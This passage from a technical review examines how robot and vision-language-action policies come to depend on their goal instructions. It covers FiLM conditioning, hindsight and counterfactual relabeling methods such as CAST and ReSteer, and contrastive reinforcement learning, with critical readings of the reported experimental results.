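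*Unpacking the Individual Components of Diffusion Policy* (Yuan, 2024) makes a similar comparison in imitation learning, with FiLM carrying the state. Diffusion Policy generates action chunks from noise and normally feeds observations into the network through FiLM. When Yuan fed them in as ordinary inputs instead, the average success rate on eight simulated manipulation tasks fell from 68% to 47%. FiLM led by 16 to 62 points on five tasks. The difference was at most 4 points on the other three, two of which were easy and one of which was too hard for either version. No policy can do these tasks without observing the scene, so here too FiLM helped with an input that the policy had to learn to use. The comparison also shows that FiLM doesn't favor goals. It strengthens the influence of whatever input passes through it, and Diffusion Policy uses it for observations, which a vision shortcut relies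 on.

### When γ and β stay constant

FiLM and hypernetworks make it easier for a policy to learn to depend on its goal. Whether it does learn this depends on the gradients that the training data supply. Suppose that a linear map computes the scales in a FiLM layer:

γ(g) = A·e(g) + a

where e(g) is an embedding of the goal. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to γ on one training example. The gradient with respect to A is then the average of δ·e(g)ᵀ over the training data. If the rest of the network can already predict every demonstrated action from the state, the loss is at its minimum, δ is zero on every example and A stops changing. If A was near zero at that point, γ is nearly the same for every goal. The layer still rescales features, but by fixed amounts, and the policy is goal-free in spite of its architecture. The same calculation applies to β, and to a hypernetwork that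 starts with W = 0 as Beck and colleagues recommend.

This outcome is possible but not inevitable. Early in training, the network predicts actions badly from either source, δ is far from zero, and A starts to change at the same time as the weights that process the image. If red blocks and the word "red" always occur together, the network can reduce its loss through either of them and may end up using both. Once the state predicts the goal, the data can't favor the solution that uses the instruction. The architecture can still influence which solution the network learns, and on the ALOHA robot its influence seems to have been decisive.

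A better reason to hope that FiLM helps with goal swaps is that γ and β depend on the instruction and not on the scene. Suppose one table in the training set always appears with the instruction "red", while other tables appear sometimes with "red" and sometimes with "blue". The demonstrations at the other tables train the FiLM layer to amplify blue features when the instruction is "blue". The layer then applies the same amplification when someone asks for blue at the first table, even though no demonstration paired that table with "blue". With concatenation, nothing in the first layer ties the word's effect to blue features in this way, so the network may learn to use the word only in scenes where training required it.

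The weak point of this argument is that the layers after the FiLM layer still receive visual information about the table, and can learn to reach for the red object whenever they see that table, however strong the blue features are. FiLM lets the goal influence the action but doesn't stop the policy from relying on vision alone. Fang and colleagues' LIBERO-CF scenes would be a good test of whether the policy follows the goal or the visual shortcut, since the objects named in the new instructions often appear as targets elsewhere in LIBERO.

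In a FiLM policy like OpenVLA-OFT+, γ and β don't depend on the image, so researchers can compute and compare them for different instructions without running a robot. If "pick up the ketchup" and "pick up the milk" yield nearly identical vectors, the FiLM layers do little to distinguish those goals. If the vectors differ, the visual features carry information about the goal, but testing whether the actions follow it requires a goal swap.

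## Relabeling data with goals that were not pursued

When the state alone predicts every demonstrated action, training does not push a FiLM layer or a hypernetwork to use the goal. Relabeling changes the data by pairing recorded states with goals the robot was not pursuing at the time. Whether this makes a policy follow its goal depends on whether the added goals are paired with different actions.

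### Goals the robot happened to reach

Hindsight relabeling takes its extra goals from outcomes the robot produced. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) used it in *Hindsight Experience Replay* for reinforcement learning in which the robot receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches its goal. A robot that never reaches the goal gets the same reward whatever it does and learns nothing. Their method stores each episode once with the original goal and again with a goal the robot did reach, and recomputes the rewards. If the robot was supposed to push a box to one spot and pushed it to another, the episode becomes a successful example of pushing the box to the second spot. The relabeled record is still valid because the goal influences the robot's actions but not the physics.

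One test problem has a state of n bits, actions that each flip one bit, and a target pattern as the goal. A standard algorithm solved it for up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 bits with relabeling. On a simulated robot arm with three tasks (pushing, sliding, and picking up and placing), the algorithm used learned none of the tasks without relabeling and learned all three almost perfectly with it. The best extra goals were states that the robot reached later in the same episode. States drawn at random from all of training worked less well, probably because the robot usually hadn't reached them in the episode being relabeled, so the episode was still a failure.

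Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, dropped the rewards and treated every trajectory as a demonstration of how to get where it went. From a trajectory of T steps they extract the examples

(s_t, a_t, g = s_{t+h}, h) for all t and h > 0 with t + h ≤ T

Each relabeled example records that a_t is a good action in state s_t when the goal is s_{t+h} and h steps remain. The policy learns from these examples by ordinary imitation, collects new trajectories, and repeats. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this can work even without collecting new trajectories. In a deterministic environment, if a policy stays within ε of the best solution to the imitation problem for every state, goal and horizon, its probability of reaching the goal is less than εT below the best possible. The theorem assumes that the data-collecting policy had full support,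 meaning that it gave every action some chance in every state.

Demonstrations of one task per scene violate that assumption. Suppose that every trajectory recorded at a certain table ends with the gripper on the red block. Relabeling each trajectory with its final outcome produces the goal "red" again. Relabeling with intermediate states produces several goals for the starting state, such as points a quarter of the way and halfway to the red block, but the first movement is the same for all of them. At the starting state, I(A; G | S) is therefore still zero, even though the uncertainty about the goal, H(G | S), is above zero. The data also contains no examples of reaching for a blue block.

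Andrychowicz and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their experiments drew a new random target for each episode, and the robot's unskilled early movements sent the box to many places. Robot demonstrations are often much more uniform. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, Lian and colleagues found that a VLA trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions.

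### Changing the label, the action or both

In one image from the table with two blocks, the arm is starting to move toward the red one. A developer could change the image's label from "pick up the red block" to "grab the block on the left", or describe each segment of the motion in more detail. The new label is true and may teach the policy more language, but the recorded action is still a move toward the red block. Changing the label to "pick up the blue block" without changing the action would train the policy to move toward the red block when told to pick up the blue one.

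Counterfactual relabeling keeps the image but changes both the instruction and the actions. For example, it can pair the image with the instruction "pick up the blue block" and actions that would reach the blue block from the arm's position in that image. A new demonstration provides the same contrast with the original example and also records what the cameras see as the arm moves to the blue block, but someone has to steer the arm or write a controller that does.

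Adding 90 episodes that reach for blue to every 100 in the original data makes the two goals equally common and raises the limit on I(A; G | S) from 0.29 bits to 1 bit. A policy that always reaches for red would then be wrong in half of the training episodes. The first 20 added episodes provide most of the gain, raising the limit to 0.74 bits, and 45 raise it to 0.93.

Added episodes that start from rest raise the limit only at the start of an episode. They don't raise it once the gripper is halfway to the red block, so preparing a policy for a change of goal mid-episode requires added data that branches off from the middle of recorded trajectories.

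### How CAST generates alternatives

*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates such branches for mobile robots that navigate by camera. It starts with recordings that have no instructions, collected from wheeled robots, four-legged robots and small off-road vehicles.

The program first cuts each trajectory into segments and uses the robot's motion to label each segment with one of six atomic commands: turn left, turn right, adjust left, adjust right, go forward or stop. A small network, the atomic policy, then learns to produce an action chunk from a camera image and an atomic command. This policy follows its commands well because each command summarizes the action paired with it.

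Next, a vision-language model generates instructions from frames of each trajectory, describing what the robot did, such as moving down a hallway. It also checks the instructions against the sequence of atomic commands and removes any that don't match. Up to this point, the method is hindsight relabeling with language instructions as goals.

The counterfactual step starts from decision points, which are the boundaries between atomic segments. The vision-language model receives the images, atomic commands and existing instructions, picks a decision point, and proposes something else the robot could have done there, along with the atomic command that would start it. If the robot drove straight down a corridor, the proposal might be "navigate along the left wall", with "adjust left" as the command. The atomic policy turns the image and the command into actions, which become a new ending for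 the trajectory. The new training example combines the proposed instruction with the recorded trajectory up to the decision point and the generated ending after it. The old and new instructions are paired with the same actions before the decision point, so the data contrasts them only from that point onward.

Glossop and colleagues motivate this design with a lemma. Let C be the atomic command that describes an action. In their model of the data, the instruction determines the action and the action determines the command, so the command can't contain more information about the instruction than the action does. In symbols,

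I(A; G | S) ≥ I(C; G | S) = H(C | S) − H(C | S, G)

The right-hand side is large when many atomic commands occur in the same state and each instruction fits only one of them. If the robot always turned left at a certain junction, H(C | S) is zero there, and so is the lemma's lower limit. If CAST adds an instruction that requires turning right and another that requires going forward, and all three are equally common, H(C | S) becomes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. H(C | S, G) is zero because each instruction fits a single command, so the action carries at least 1.58 bits about the instruction. Rewording the original instruction instead would increase H(G | S) but leave the lower limit at zero.

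The lemma concerns the training data. Glossop and colleagues assume that a policy trained on such data will follow instructions better, and they call this assumption "a reasonable, though simple, conceptual model". The lemma would also hold if the vision-language model consistently paired "turn right at the corner" with a left turn, because mutual information doesn't measure whether an action matches its instruction.

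Mistakes of this kind do occur. Eleven people judged 20 hindsight labels and 20 counterfactual ones, and rated about 60% of the hindsight labels and 70% of the counterfactual ones correct. They counted a counterfactual label as wrong if the generated path would have hit something. Errors on this scale could destroy most of the information in the data. If 30% of the labels in a balanced two-block dataset named the wrong block, I(A; G | S) would fall from 1 bit to 0.12 bits. But reaching for the named block would still be more than twice as common as reaching for the other one, so a policy that takes the most likely action would reach for the named block. This may be why training on such noisy labels works at all.

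### What CAST changed

Glossop and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on the augmented data and called the result CounterfactualVLA. They compared it with a standard VLA trained on the same hindsight labels but no counterfactuals, so the comparison separates the effect of adding alternative actions from that of describing the existing ones. They tested both policies on 27 instructions in an office hallway, a kitchen area and a park, with five trials per instruction.

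CounterfactualVLA has a reported success rate of 53%, an improvement of 27% over the standard VLA. The 27% must mean percentage points, because a relative improvement of that size would put the standard VLA at 42%, far above its results on the individual instructions. Across those instructions, CounterfactualVLA succeeded in 68 of 135 trials (50%) and the standard VLA in 23 (17%), a gap of 33 points. The two sets of figures don't quite agree, but in both, CounterfactualVLA succeeded at least twice as often.

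Most of the 27 instructions don't test directly whether the policy depends on its goal, since a robot might move along the windows without being told to. Four pairs of instructions ask for opposite sides of the same kind of object and come close to a goal swap. The table gives successes out of five for each side:

| Instructions | Standard VLA (left, right) | CounterfactualVLA (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
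| Along the glass wall on the left / right | 0, 0 | 4, 2 |
| To the left / right of the chair | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| To the left / right of the pole | 0, 1 | 4, 2 |
| To the left / right of the pillar | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |

On the first three pairs, CounterfactualVLA succeeded in 17 of 30 trials and the standard VLA in two. At the pillar, the standard VLA did better, going to the requested side in all ten trials. If the robot started from the same place each time, the standard VLA can't have been ignoring the instruction there. It isn't clear why it followed instructions at the pillar and almost nowhere else. With so few trials per instruction, the total is more reliable than any single row.

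Glossop and colleagues also trained a small network with FiLM conditioning on the CAST data, and it succeeded in 44 trials in total (33%). This was nearly twice the standard VLA's success rate, even though the VLA's pretrained model was much better at understanding language, which suggests that the counterfactual data mattered more than the size of the model. They also tried using the same components at run time, with a vision-language model choosing an atomic command at each moment and the atomic policy carrying it out. This succeeded in only 26 trials (19%). They suggest that relabeling in hindsight has an advantage because it can skip states where the vision-language model has no sensible alternative to propose, whereas a planner has to choose a command wherever the robot is.

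For manipulation, Glossop and colleagues applied CAST to the Bridge data and tested six tasks ten times each. With distractor objects on the table, the standard VLA succeeded in 19 of 60 trials. They report 35 successes for CounterfactualVLA, but its per-task results add up to 32, so its success rate was between 1.7 and 1.8 times as high. Without distractors, there was no real difference between the two policies, which had 35 and 32 successes. This pattern would be expected if counterfactual data improves the choice of object but does little for the skill of moving it.

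The results for individual tasks are inconsistent, though. When the instruction was to put a mushroom in a pot, with distractors present, the standard VLA never succeeded and CounterfactualVLA succeeded eight times. When the instruction named a plate instead, the standard VLA succeeded eight times and CounterfactualVLA four. A policy that puts the mushroom on the plate regardless of the instruction would score like the standard VLA if the plate was among the distractors in the other tasks.

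### Branching from the middle of a task

Chen and colleagues propose ReSteer, a method that targets mid-episode switches. They give further evidence that a policy relies more on the image and less on the instruction as a task proceeds. They recorded two trajectories that began in the same scene under different instructions, then trained a linear probe to tell them apart from the policy's visual features. The probe succeeded only after the gripper had grasped something. From then on, a policy can infer the old instruction from the image.

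They target steerability. Let P_j(s) be the probability that the policy completes task j when given the instruction for j in state s. A state that the policy can reach while doing task i is steerable to j if P_j(s) is above some threshold. This measure counts only completed tasks, so it reflects both the policy's responsiveness to the instruction and its skill at the task.

Measuring steerability exhaustively is expensive. With n tasks, k switching points per task and r repetitions, a single evaluation requires

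n(n − 1) · k · r

trials. For the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal, with a switch at every fifth step up to step 100 and ten repetitions, that comes to about 18,000. Fifty tasks would need 490,000.

ReSteer avoids most of this by using the mutual information between instruction and action to find the states that need help. At each state on a recorded run, it draws 32 action chunks under each instruction and estimates how much more the actions vary across instructions than within one. For two equally likely instructions i and j, the mutual information, measured in nats, satisfies

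I(A; G | S = s) ≥ ½ · TV²

where TV is the total variation distance between the two action distributions, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that never overlap. If a policy must change its actions by at least ε to switch tasks, any state with less than ε²/2 nats can't be steerable in both directions. A low score thus rules steerability out. But Chen and colleagues also saw policies respond strongly to the instruction by doing the wrong thing, and choosing states with low scores misses those failures. Across models and training variants, the correlation between mutual information and measured steerability was 0.74, and it exceeded 0.9 among variants of π0.5.

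At the chosen states, ReSteer generates the missing examples of the robot switching to a different instruction. Suppose the gripper is halfway to a bowl and the new instruction asks for the wine bottle. ReSteer sorts states into three stages (before the grasp, transporting and placing) using cues such as the gripper's opening and its distance from the object. It then searches the wine-bottle demonstrations for the state in the same stage that the arm can reach by the shortest path. The arm moves there in a straight line, and the policy continues under the wine-bottle instruction. If it succeeds, the whole run becomes training data, including the turn away from the bowl.

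After fine-tuning on these runs, the policy attempts more switches, and the developers fine-tune it again on the successful ones. Chen and colleagues added this stage because the policy often switched unreliably when trained on generated transitions alone.

On LIBERO-Goal, the generated data raised π0.5's steerability by 8.8 points from a baseline of 40%, and the full method raised it by 10 to 11, so about half of the attempted switches still fail. The gains were largest for late switches, when the original policy was most likely to continue its first task. Chen and colleagues also tested a CAST-style variant that trained on only the first few actions of each generated transition, and it improved steerability less than ReSteer did. Complete trajectories plausibly help because a policy that has turned toward the new object must still finish the task from a position that few demonstrations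 pass through. However, this variant used ReSteer's own generator, so the result is weak evidence about CAST itself.

The improvement was larger on a real arm in a small kitchen scene with four tasks. The pretrained π0.5 succeeded in 7% of switches between tasks. Fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations of the four tasks raised this to 33%, and ReSteer, without the practice stage, raised it to 73%. Ordinary fine-tuning left the robot poor at switching even though its success rate on single tasks was 90%, compared with 85% for ReSteer. The results that Chen and colleagues list for five individual switches average 24%, 40% and 84% for the three policies, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, but the policies rank in the same order.

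Choosing states by mutual information helped little on the real arm. For one task switch, from closing the oven to putting a bowl in the sink, 50 trajectories starting from low-information states led to 80% success, compared with 75% for 50 chosen at random. In simulation, performance improved more steadily with this method as data grew.

All of these switches were between tasks the policy had already learned. ReSteer shows that added data can make a policy follow a goal that has just changed, but the experiments don't test goals that are new to the policy.

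### More tasks, smaller gains

Hou and Zhao (2026) collected new demonstrations for *LangGap* instead of relabeling old ones. They wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes by changing the object, the destination, the description of which bowl to take, or the type of action. π0.5 completed 93.8% of trials on the 40 original tasks but only 21.4% on the new ones. π0.5 failed all 260 trials in which only the object's destination changed.

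They then used scripted controllers to record about 2,400 demonstrations of 16 of the new tasks and fine-tuned π0.5 on various mixtures. These are the success rates on the new tasks included in each mixture, in percent:

| Tasks in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 new | 3.75 | 90.0 |
| 5 new, 1 original | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| Same 5 new, 40 original | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 16 new | 26.2 | 6.2 |
| 16 new, 40 original | 26.2 | 27.5 |

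A policy trained on a single task can succeed by memorizing it, as Hou and Zhao acknowledge, so the first row is not evidence of instruction following. The second row shows some real progress from zero, but it nearly disappears when the 40 original tasks are added to the mixture, an effect Hou and Zhao call dilution. The progress may disappear because the new demonstrations made up only about an eighth of that mixture, so the policy could reach a low loss while largely ignoring them. By comparison, ReSteer weighted its generated data three to one over the original LIBERO data. But the share of new data can't be the whole explanation, because the last mixture was more than half new demonstrations and improved the 16 tasks by only 1.3 points.

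Hou and Zhao conclude that the model's capacity to learn diverse instructions is severely insufficient. The fourth row makes this hard to accept without further tests. The policy had about 150 demonstrations of each task and nothing else to learn, yet it ended up far worse at those tasks than before fine-tuning. The cause could be a limit of the model, poor scripted demonstrations, or the light fine-tuning method (LoRA with eight examples per batch on a single consumer graphics card). Fine-tuning the same way on scripted demonstrations of the original tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

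The added data also did little for instructions outside the training set, so balancing the data at some tables evidently didn't teach this policy to follow instructions in general. On all 59 new tasks, the 45-task mixture raised average success from 21.4% to 22.8%, and the 56-task mixture lowered it to 20.4%. Excluding the 16 tasks that were in the second mixture, success on the other 43 fell from about 20% before fine-tuning to about 18%. Success with changed destinations rose from zero to between 5% and 6%. Success on the original tasks fell from 93.8% to 89.5% with the first mixture and to 85.5% with the second.

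### Who performs the alternative

Generating counterfactual data requires a source of actions that already follow the alternative goal. Otherwise the policy being repaired would have to demonstrate the behavior it lacks. CAST gets these actions from a policy that only has to follow six simple commands, and Hou and Zhao get them from scripted controllers. ReSteer moves the arm in a straight line to a familiar position, where the policy can use its existing skill at the second task.

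Each of these sources limits which goals the data can cover. CAST's commands depend only on the robot's motion, so "turn left" means the same thing in a corridor and in a park. Manipulation has no equally simple vocabulary, because how to grasp an object depends on its shape and position. Glossop and colleagues expect that extending CAST to manipulation will take more care. ReSteer assumes that tasks consist of grasping, transporting and placing, and that a straight path between two matching states is usually unobstructed. It discards failed runs, which keeps infeasible actions out of the training data but also removes the hardest switches. If the policy never completes a certain switch, the practice stage has no successes to learn from.

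Stopping is an exception because it requires almost no skill. A developer could take any recorded image, add the instruction "remain still", and pair it with an action chunk that holds the arm in place. This would supply contrasting examples from the middle of a reach, where the policy in *DeRail* often failed to stop. "Stop" is already one of CAST's atomic commands, although none of its 27 test instructions asked the robot to stop. The developer would still need to exclude states where holding still is unsafe, such as when the robot is pouring a hot liquid.

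## Contrastive objectives over goals

Counterfactual relabeling needs a source of actions for every goal it adds. Contrastive objectives don't, because their negatives come from existing data. They train a network to match each recorded example with its own goal rather than with the goals of other examples. A network that ignores the goal can't do this, so the loss appears to rule out that defect, which imitation allows.

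### Choosing one goal out of a batch

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced contrastive reinforcement learning in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. The method trains two networks. The actor is the goal-conditioned policy, and the critic scores how well an action serves a goal:

f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g)

Here φ(s, a) is a vector that represents the state and action together, and ψ(g) is a vector that represents the goal. Each training step takes a batch of B recorded state-action pairs. Hindsight relabeling supplies a goal gᵢ for each pair, namely a state that the agent reached later in the same trajectory. The critic then has to pick out each pair's own goal from all B goals in the batch, and the InfoNCE loss measures how well it does:

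L = −(1/B) Σᵢ ln [ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gⱼ) ]

The fraction is the probability that the critic assigns to the right answer. If the critic ignores the goal, it gives all B goals the same score, so the fraction is 1/B and the loss is ln B. For the batch of 256 that Eysenbach and colleagues used, that loss is 5.5 nats, or 8 bits. In the two-block scene, by comparison, using the goal could lower an imitation-trained policy's loss by at most 0.29 bits.

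The actor learns by adjusting its actions to raise f(s, a, g) for the goal it receives. This works if high scores mean that the action makes the goal more likely, which is nearly what the loss ensures. The critic with the lowest loss has the score

f*(s, a, g) = ln [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ] + b(s, a)

where p(g | s, a) is the probability of reaching g later, with early arrivals weighted more heavily, and b is any function of the state and action. The function b is arbitrary because adding the same amount to all B scores for a state-action pair leaves the fraction unchanged.

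This freedom can weaken the actor's dependence on its goal. If b were large for reaching toward the red block, the actor would reach for that block whatever its goal, and the InfoNCE loss would be no higher. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the square of ln Σⱼ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gⱼ), which keeps b close to constant. Their main version removes this freedom by using a different loss, which trains the critic as a binary classifier on each pairing of a state-action pair with a goal.

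### Matching goals to states

A loss below ln B proves that the critic uses the goal. It doesn't prove that the critic ranks actions differently for different goals, which is what the actor needs. The average loss can't fall below ln B − I(S, A; G), and by the chain rule

I(S, A; G) = I(S; G) + I(A; G | S)

A critic can gain the whole of I(S; G) by matching goals to states, without considering the action.

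Suppose the data come from 16 tables that look different, each with a red and a blue block, and the goals are pictures of the gripper on one of the blocks. If all the tables and blocks are equally common, recognizing the table lowers the contrastive loss by about ln 16 ≈ 2.8 nats, and using the action as well lowers it by another ln 2 ≈ 0.7. In a batch of 256, the loss falls from 5.5 to about 2.8 with the table alone, and to about 2.1 with both. If the robot reaches for red 95% of the time, using the action lowers the loss by only 0.2 nats.

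A perfect critic would still guide the actor correctly. Its score, leaving out b, splits the same way:

ln [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ] = ln [ p(g | s) / p(g) ] + ln [ p(g | s, a) / p(g | s) ]

The term ln [p(g | s) / p(g)] is the same for every action, so it does not affect which action scores highest. The remaining term is the log-ratio ln π(a | s, g) − ln π(a | s) for the policy that produced the data. The objection therefore applies to imperfect critics, which includes all trained critics. Once a critic has learned to match tables, most of its loss is gone, and small errors in its scores can be larger than the differences between actions. And if every trajectory at a table ends on the red block, even a perfect critic has no information about how to reach the blue one.

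If the wrong answers were drawn from goals that the agent reached from the same state, the state would no longer identify the right answer, and the shortcut would disappear. A critic could then gain at most I(A; G | S). Training in a single maze comes closer to this than training on many different tables because all the goals lie in one scene, but the agent's position still predicts which goals it will reach next.

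The choice of goals for training the actor also matters. Imitation can use only goals that match the recorded action, but the critic can score any action for any goal, so the actor can practice on states and goals that never occurred together. Eysenbach and colleagues drew these goals at random. When they instead used future states from the same trajectory, performance was consistently poor. Mixing the two did much better but was still not the best. They suggest that future states are too easy as goals. Another possible reason is that when the goals always come from the same trajectory, the actor can often guess the goal from the state.

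### From simulated mazes to a real arm

The original experiments compared contrastive reinforcement learning with an actor-critic algorithm with hindsight relabeling, goal-conditioned imitation, and a model that predicts future states. The tasks were simulated reaching, pushing, picking and navigation. With exact positions as input and five training runs per method, only contrastive reinforcement learning solved the hardest task, moving a block from one bin to another. With camera images as input, it succeeded less than half the time on that task and on a pushing task, but the other methods made no progress on either. The predictive model did best at guiding a four-legged robot through a U-shaped maze, where the goal was only a pair of coordinates.

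Eysenbach and colleagues also trained their contrastive method on fixed datasets from the AntMaze benchmark, adding an imitation term to the actor's objective. Averaged over the four medium and large mazes, the scores out of 100 were 0 for goal-free imitation, 48.7 for goal-conditioned imitation, 57.1 for IQL (a reinforcement learning method without relabeling) and 61.7 for the contrastive method, 13 points above goal-conditioned imitation. Imitating from the state alone failed in these mazes, although it was nearly sufficient on three of the four LIBERO suites.

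In *Stabilizing Contrastive RL*, Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) tested the method on a real robot arm. They trained it offline on an expanded version of the Bridge dataset and specified each task with one goal image. On reaching for an eggplant, the method did about as well as goal-conditioned imitation and a goal-conditioned version of IQL. It succeeded in six of ten trials at placing a spoon and six of ten at pushing a can, while the other two methods made no progress on either task. We can't tell from these figures what the robot would have done in the same scene with a different goal image.

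Zheng and colleagues also describe a failure they call arm matching. Given a goal image in which a block has moved, some policies move the arm to its position in the image but leave the block where it was. These policies depend on the arm's position in the goal image when they should also depend on the block's. In one example, the IQL critic gave a high score to a state with the arm in the right place and the object in the wrong one, while the contrastive critic gave it a low score. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that their critic learns from the hardest negative examples in the batch, such as images with the same arm position and a different object position.

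*Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) introduces JaxGCRL, a benchmark of eight simulated environments that runs on a single graphics card. Training is up to 22 times as fast as with the original code, so ten million steps take about ten minutes. With ten runs per method, contrastive reinforcement learning outperformed the standard algorithms SAC, TD3 and PPO in most environments, even when SAC and TD3 used hindsight relabeling. It was the only method to learn something in all eight, but its success rate in the hardest ones was low. After 300 million steps, it reached only about 40% in a large maze and in a task where a four-legged robot pushes a ball.

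The team also compared ten contrastive losses. The variants of InfoNCE performed about equally well, and the yes-or-no loss from 2022 was among the worst. Their actor trains with future states from the same trajectory as goals, so either the advantage originally found for random goals doesn't hold everywhere, or other changes to the method make up for losing it.

Success on these benchmarks is better evidence of goal dependence than success on LIBERO. In JaxGCRL's basic walking task, the goal is a random point on a circle around the starting position, so a policy that ignored the goal would rarely reach it. Each new episode is in effect a goal swap, although the goal stays the same within an episode. The test goals also come from the same distribution as the training goals, which Bortkiewicz and colleagues list as a limitation. The tests of unfamiliar conditions changed what the agent saw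 but not the kind of goal. Zheng and colleagues varied camera angles and object colors and found some robustness, but in the 2022 work, changing the table from white to yellow cut an image-based pushing policy's success from 78% to zero.

### Giving the actor a direction

The contrastive critic represents the goal as ψ(g), but the actor usually receives the raw goal, such as a pair of coordinates. If a wall stands between the agent and the goal, the coordinates point straight through it. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) replace the actor's raw goal with its direction and distance in the critic's own space:

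v = ψ(g) − ψ(q(s)), r = ‖v‖, d = v / r

Here q(s) is the part of the state that the goal concerns, such as the position of the robot or of the object it must push. The actor receives s, d and r. In the full method, the agent also collects its training data by heading for waypoints, which are places it has visited before. It picks a new waypoint every 25 steps. At test time it heads directly for the final goal.

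They compared this method with ordinary contrastive reinforcement learning on nine tasks, with five runs each. They also tested a version that uses the new input but collects data while heading for the final goal. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached the goal at least once:

| Task | Raw goal | Direction, final goal | Direction, waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze Big | 18.3 | 28.4 | 29.9 |
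| AntMaze Hardest | 12.2 | 18.4 | 16.1 |
| Ant U-Maze | 40.8 | 46.2 | 55.0 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
| AntPush | 45.6 | 19.5 | 42.7 |
| PusherEasy | 4.4 | 74.2 | 55.4 |
| PusherHard | 28.8 | 69.0 | 47.7 |
| PusherHard Far | 12.5 | 54.1 | 47.4 |
| AntSoccer | 22.6 | 21.4 | 12.9 |

The large gains are on the three Pusher tasks, where an arm pushes a cylinder to a target. They come from the actor's input, since the version without waypoints did even better there. Extra parameters don't explain the gains, because a raw-goal actor with as many parameters as the direction-conditioned one reached only 4.7% on PusherEasy. Waypoints help mainly when the agent seldom reaches the final goal early in training, as with the humanoid, and they hurt on AntSoccer. Several of the other differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The full method trains at about 95% of the original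 speed.

Swaminathan and colleagues then tested causal dependence directly by changing only the direction input to trained policies, keeping the starting conditions and distance input the same. For a wheeled robot in a U-shaped maze, success fell from 45.8% with the correct direction to 0.2% with the reverse direction. In a puck-pushing task, it fell from 35.9% to 2.9%, even though the robot still touched the puck frequently. Giving the policy a different goal's direction also reduced success substantially.

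These interventions show that the actor's behavior is sensitive to its goal input. They don't show how reliably the robot goes to the goal it is given, because the experimenters counted only arrivals at the original goal, and not arrivals at the other goal when the robot received that goal's direction. The setup would also suit a test that switches the final goal mid-episode, since the agent already changes waypoints every 25 steps, but the evaluation kept one final goal per episode.

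### Contrastive losses in imitation learning

A contrastive loss can also shape how policies trained by imitation, which have no critic, represent their goals. *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Myers, He et al., 2023) presents GRIF, which trains one policy to accept either an instruction or a goal image. One encoder, f, turns an instruction ℓ into a vector, and another, h, turns a starting image s₀ and a goal image g into a single vector. The contrastive loss raises the similarity of f(ℓ) and h(s₀, g) when the instruction and images come from the same trajectory, and lowers it when they come from different, randomly chosen trajectories. GRIF uses both images because instructions such as "move the metal pan to the left" describe a change.

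The training data included 7,000 trajectories with instructions and 47,000 without. Myers and colleagues tested the policy on 15 new instructions across three scenes, so most instructions shared a scene with others. GRIF significantly outperformed every comparison method on eight of the 15. Imitation learning on only the labeled trajectories never succeeded. When the comparison methods failed, the robot often reached for the wrong object or put an object in the wrong place.

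This is evidence that a policy can follow new instructions in shared scenes, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contrastive loss. GRIF started from CLIP, a vision-language model already trained to match images with text, while the comparison methods used other encoders. GRIF's contrastive loss also contains no actions, so it doesn't penalize a policy that ignores the goal vector. And if each scene in the labeled data has its own task, the encoder h can match the instruction from the starting image alone.

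*Temporal Representation Alignment* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adds a second contrastive loss that matches each state with a state the robot reached later in the same trajectory. Suppose one demonstration runs from a starting state to a waypoint w, and another runs from w to a goal g. No demonstration runs from the start to g, so ordinary imitation has no example of that task. The new loss makes the vectors for w and g similar, because both follow from the same states. A policy that receives g at the start should then act roughly as if its goal were w.

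On 13 real-arm tasks made up of familiar steps in new combinations, the added loss improved performance by more than 40%. Two of these tasks had the same scene and differed only in where the spoons should go. The success rates with language instructions were:

| Task | Imitation only | GRIF | With temporal alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoons on towels | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Spoons on plates | 20% | 20% | 80% |

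If towels and plates were on the table together, this is close to a goal swap, and a policy that ignored its instruction could not have done well on both. However, there were few trials, with uncertainties of up to about 20 points. The paper's theorem bounding the error on longer tasks adds little support. For tasks twice as long as the training ones, it allows an extra squared error of 0.25 per action dimension, with actions scaled between 0 and 1, so a policy that always output 0.5 would be within the bound.

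This method's two contrastive losses also don't include actions. The improvement presumably comes from extending a policy that already responds to its goal vector to more distant goals. Fine-tuned VLAs have a different problem. They already encode the requested object, but the attention patterns that Jiang and colleagues analyzed suggest that the instruction's words contribute little to generating the action. *Long-VLA* (2025) adds a similar in-batch loss to a VLA to better align instructions with goal images, but better alignment doesn't by itself strengthen the instruction's influence on the action.

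*Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) puts the action into the comparison. It trains a verifier, a network that scores how well an action fits an image and an instruction, and uses the other actions in the batch as negatives. This solves a practical problem, since robot datasets contain only successful demonstrations and invented failures tend to look unrealistic. But the chain rule applies here as well:

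I(S, G; A) = I(S; A) + I(A; G | S)

An action from another scene usually doesn't fit the image, so the verifier can reject it without using the instruction. The method also rewords the instructions, but this doesn't add a different action for the same scene.

### Instability, batch size and false negatives

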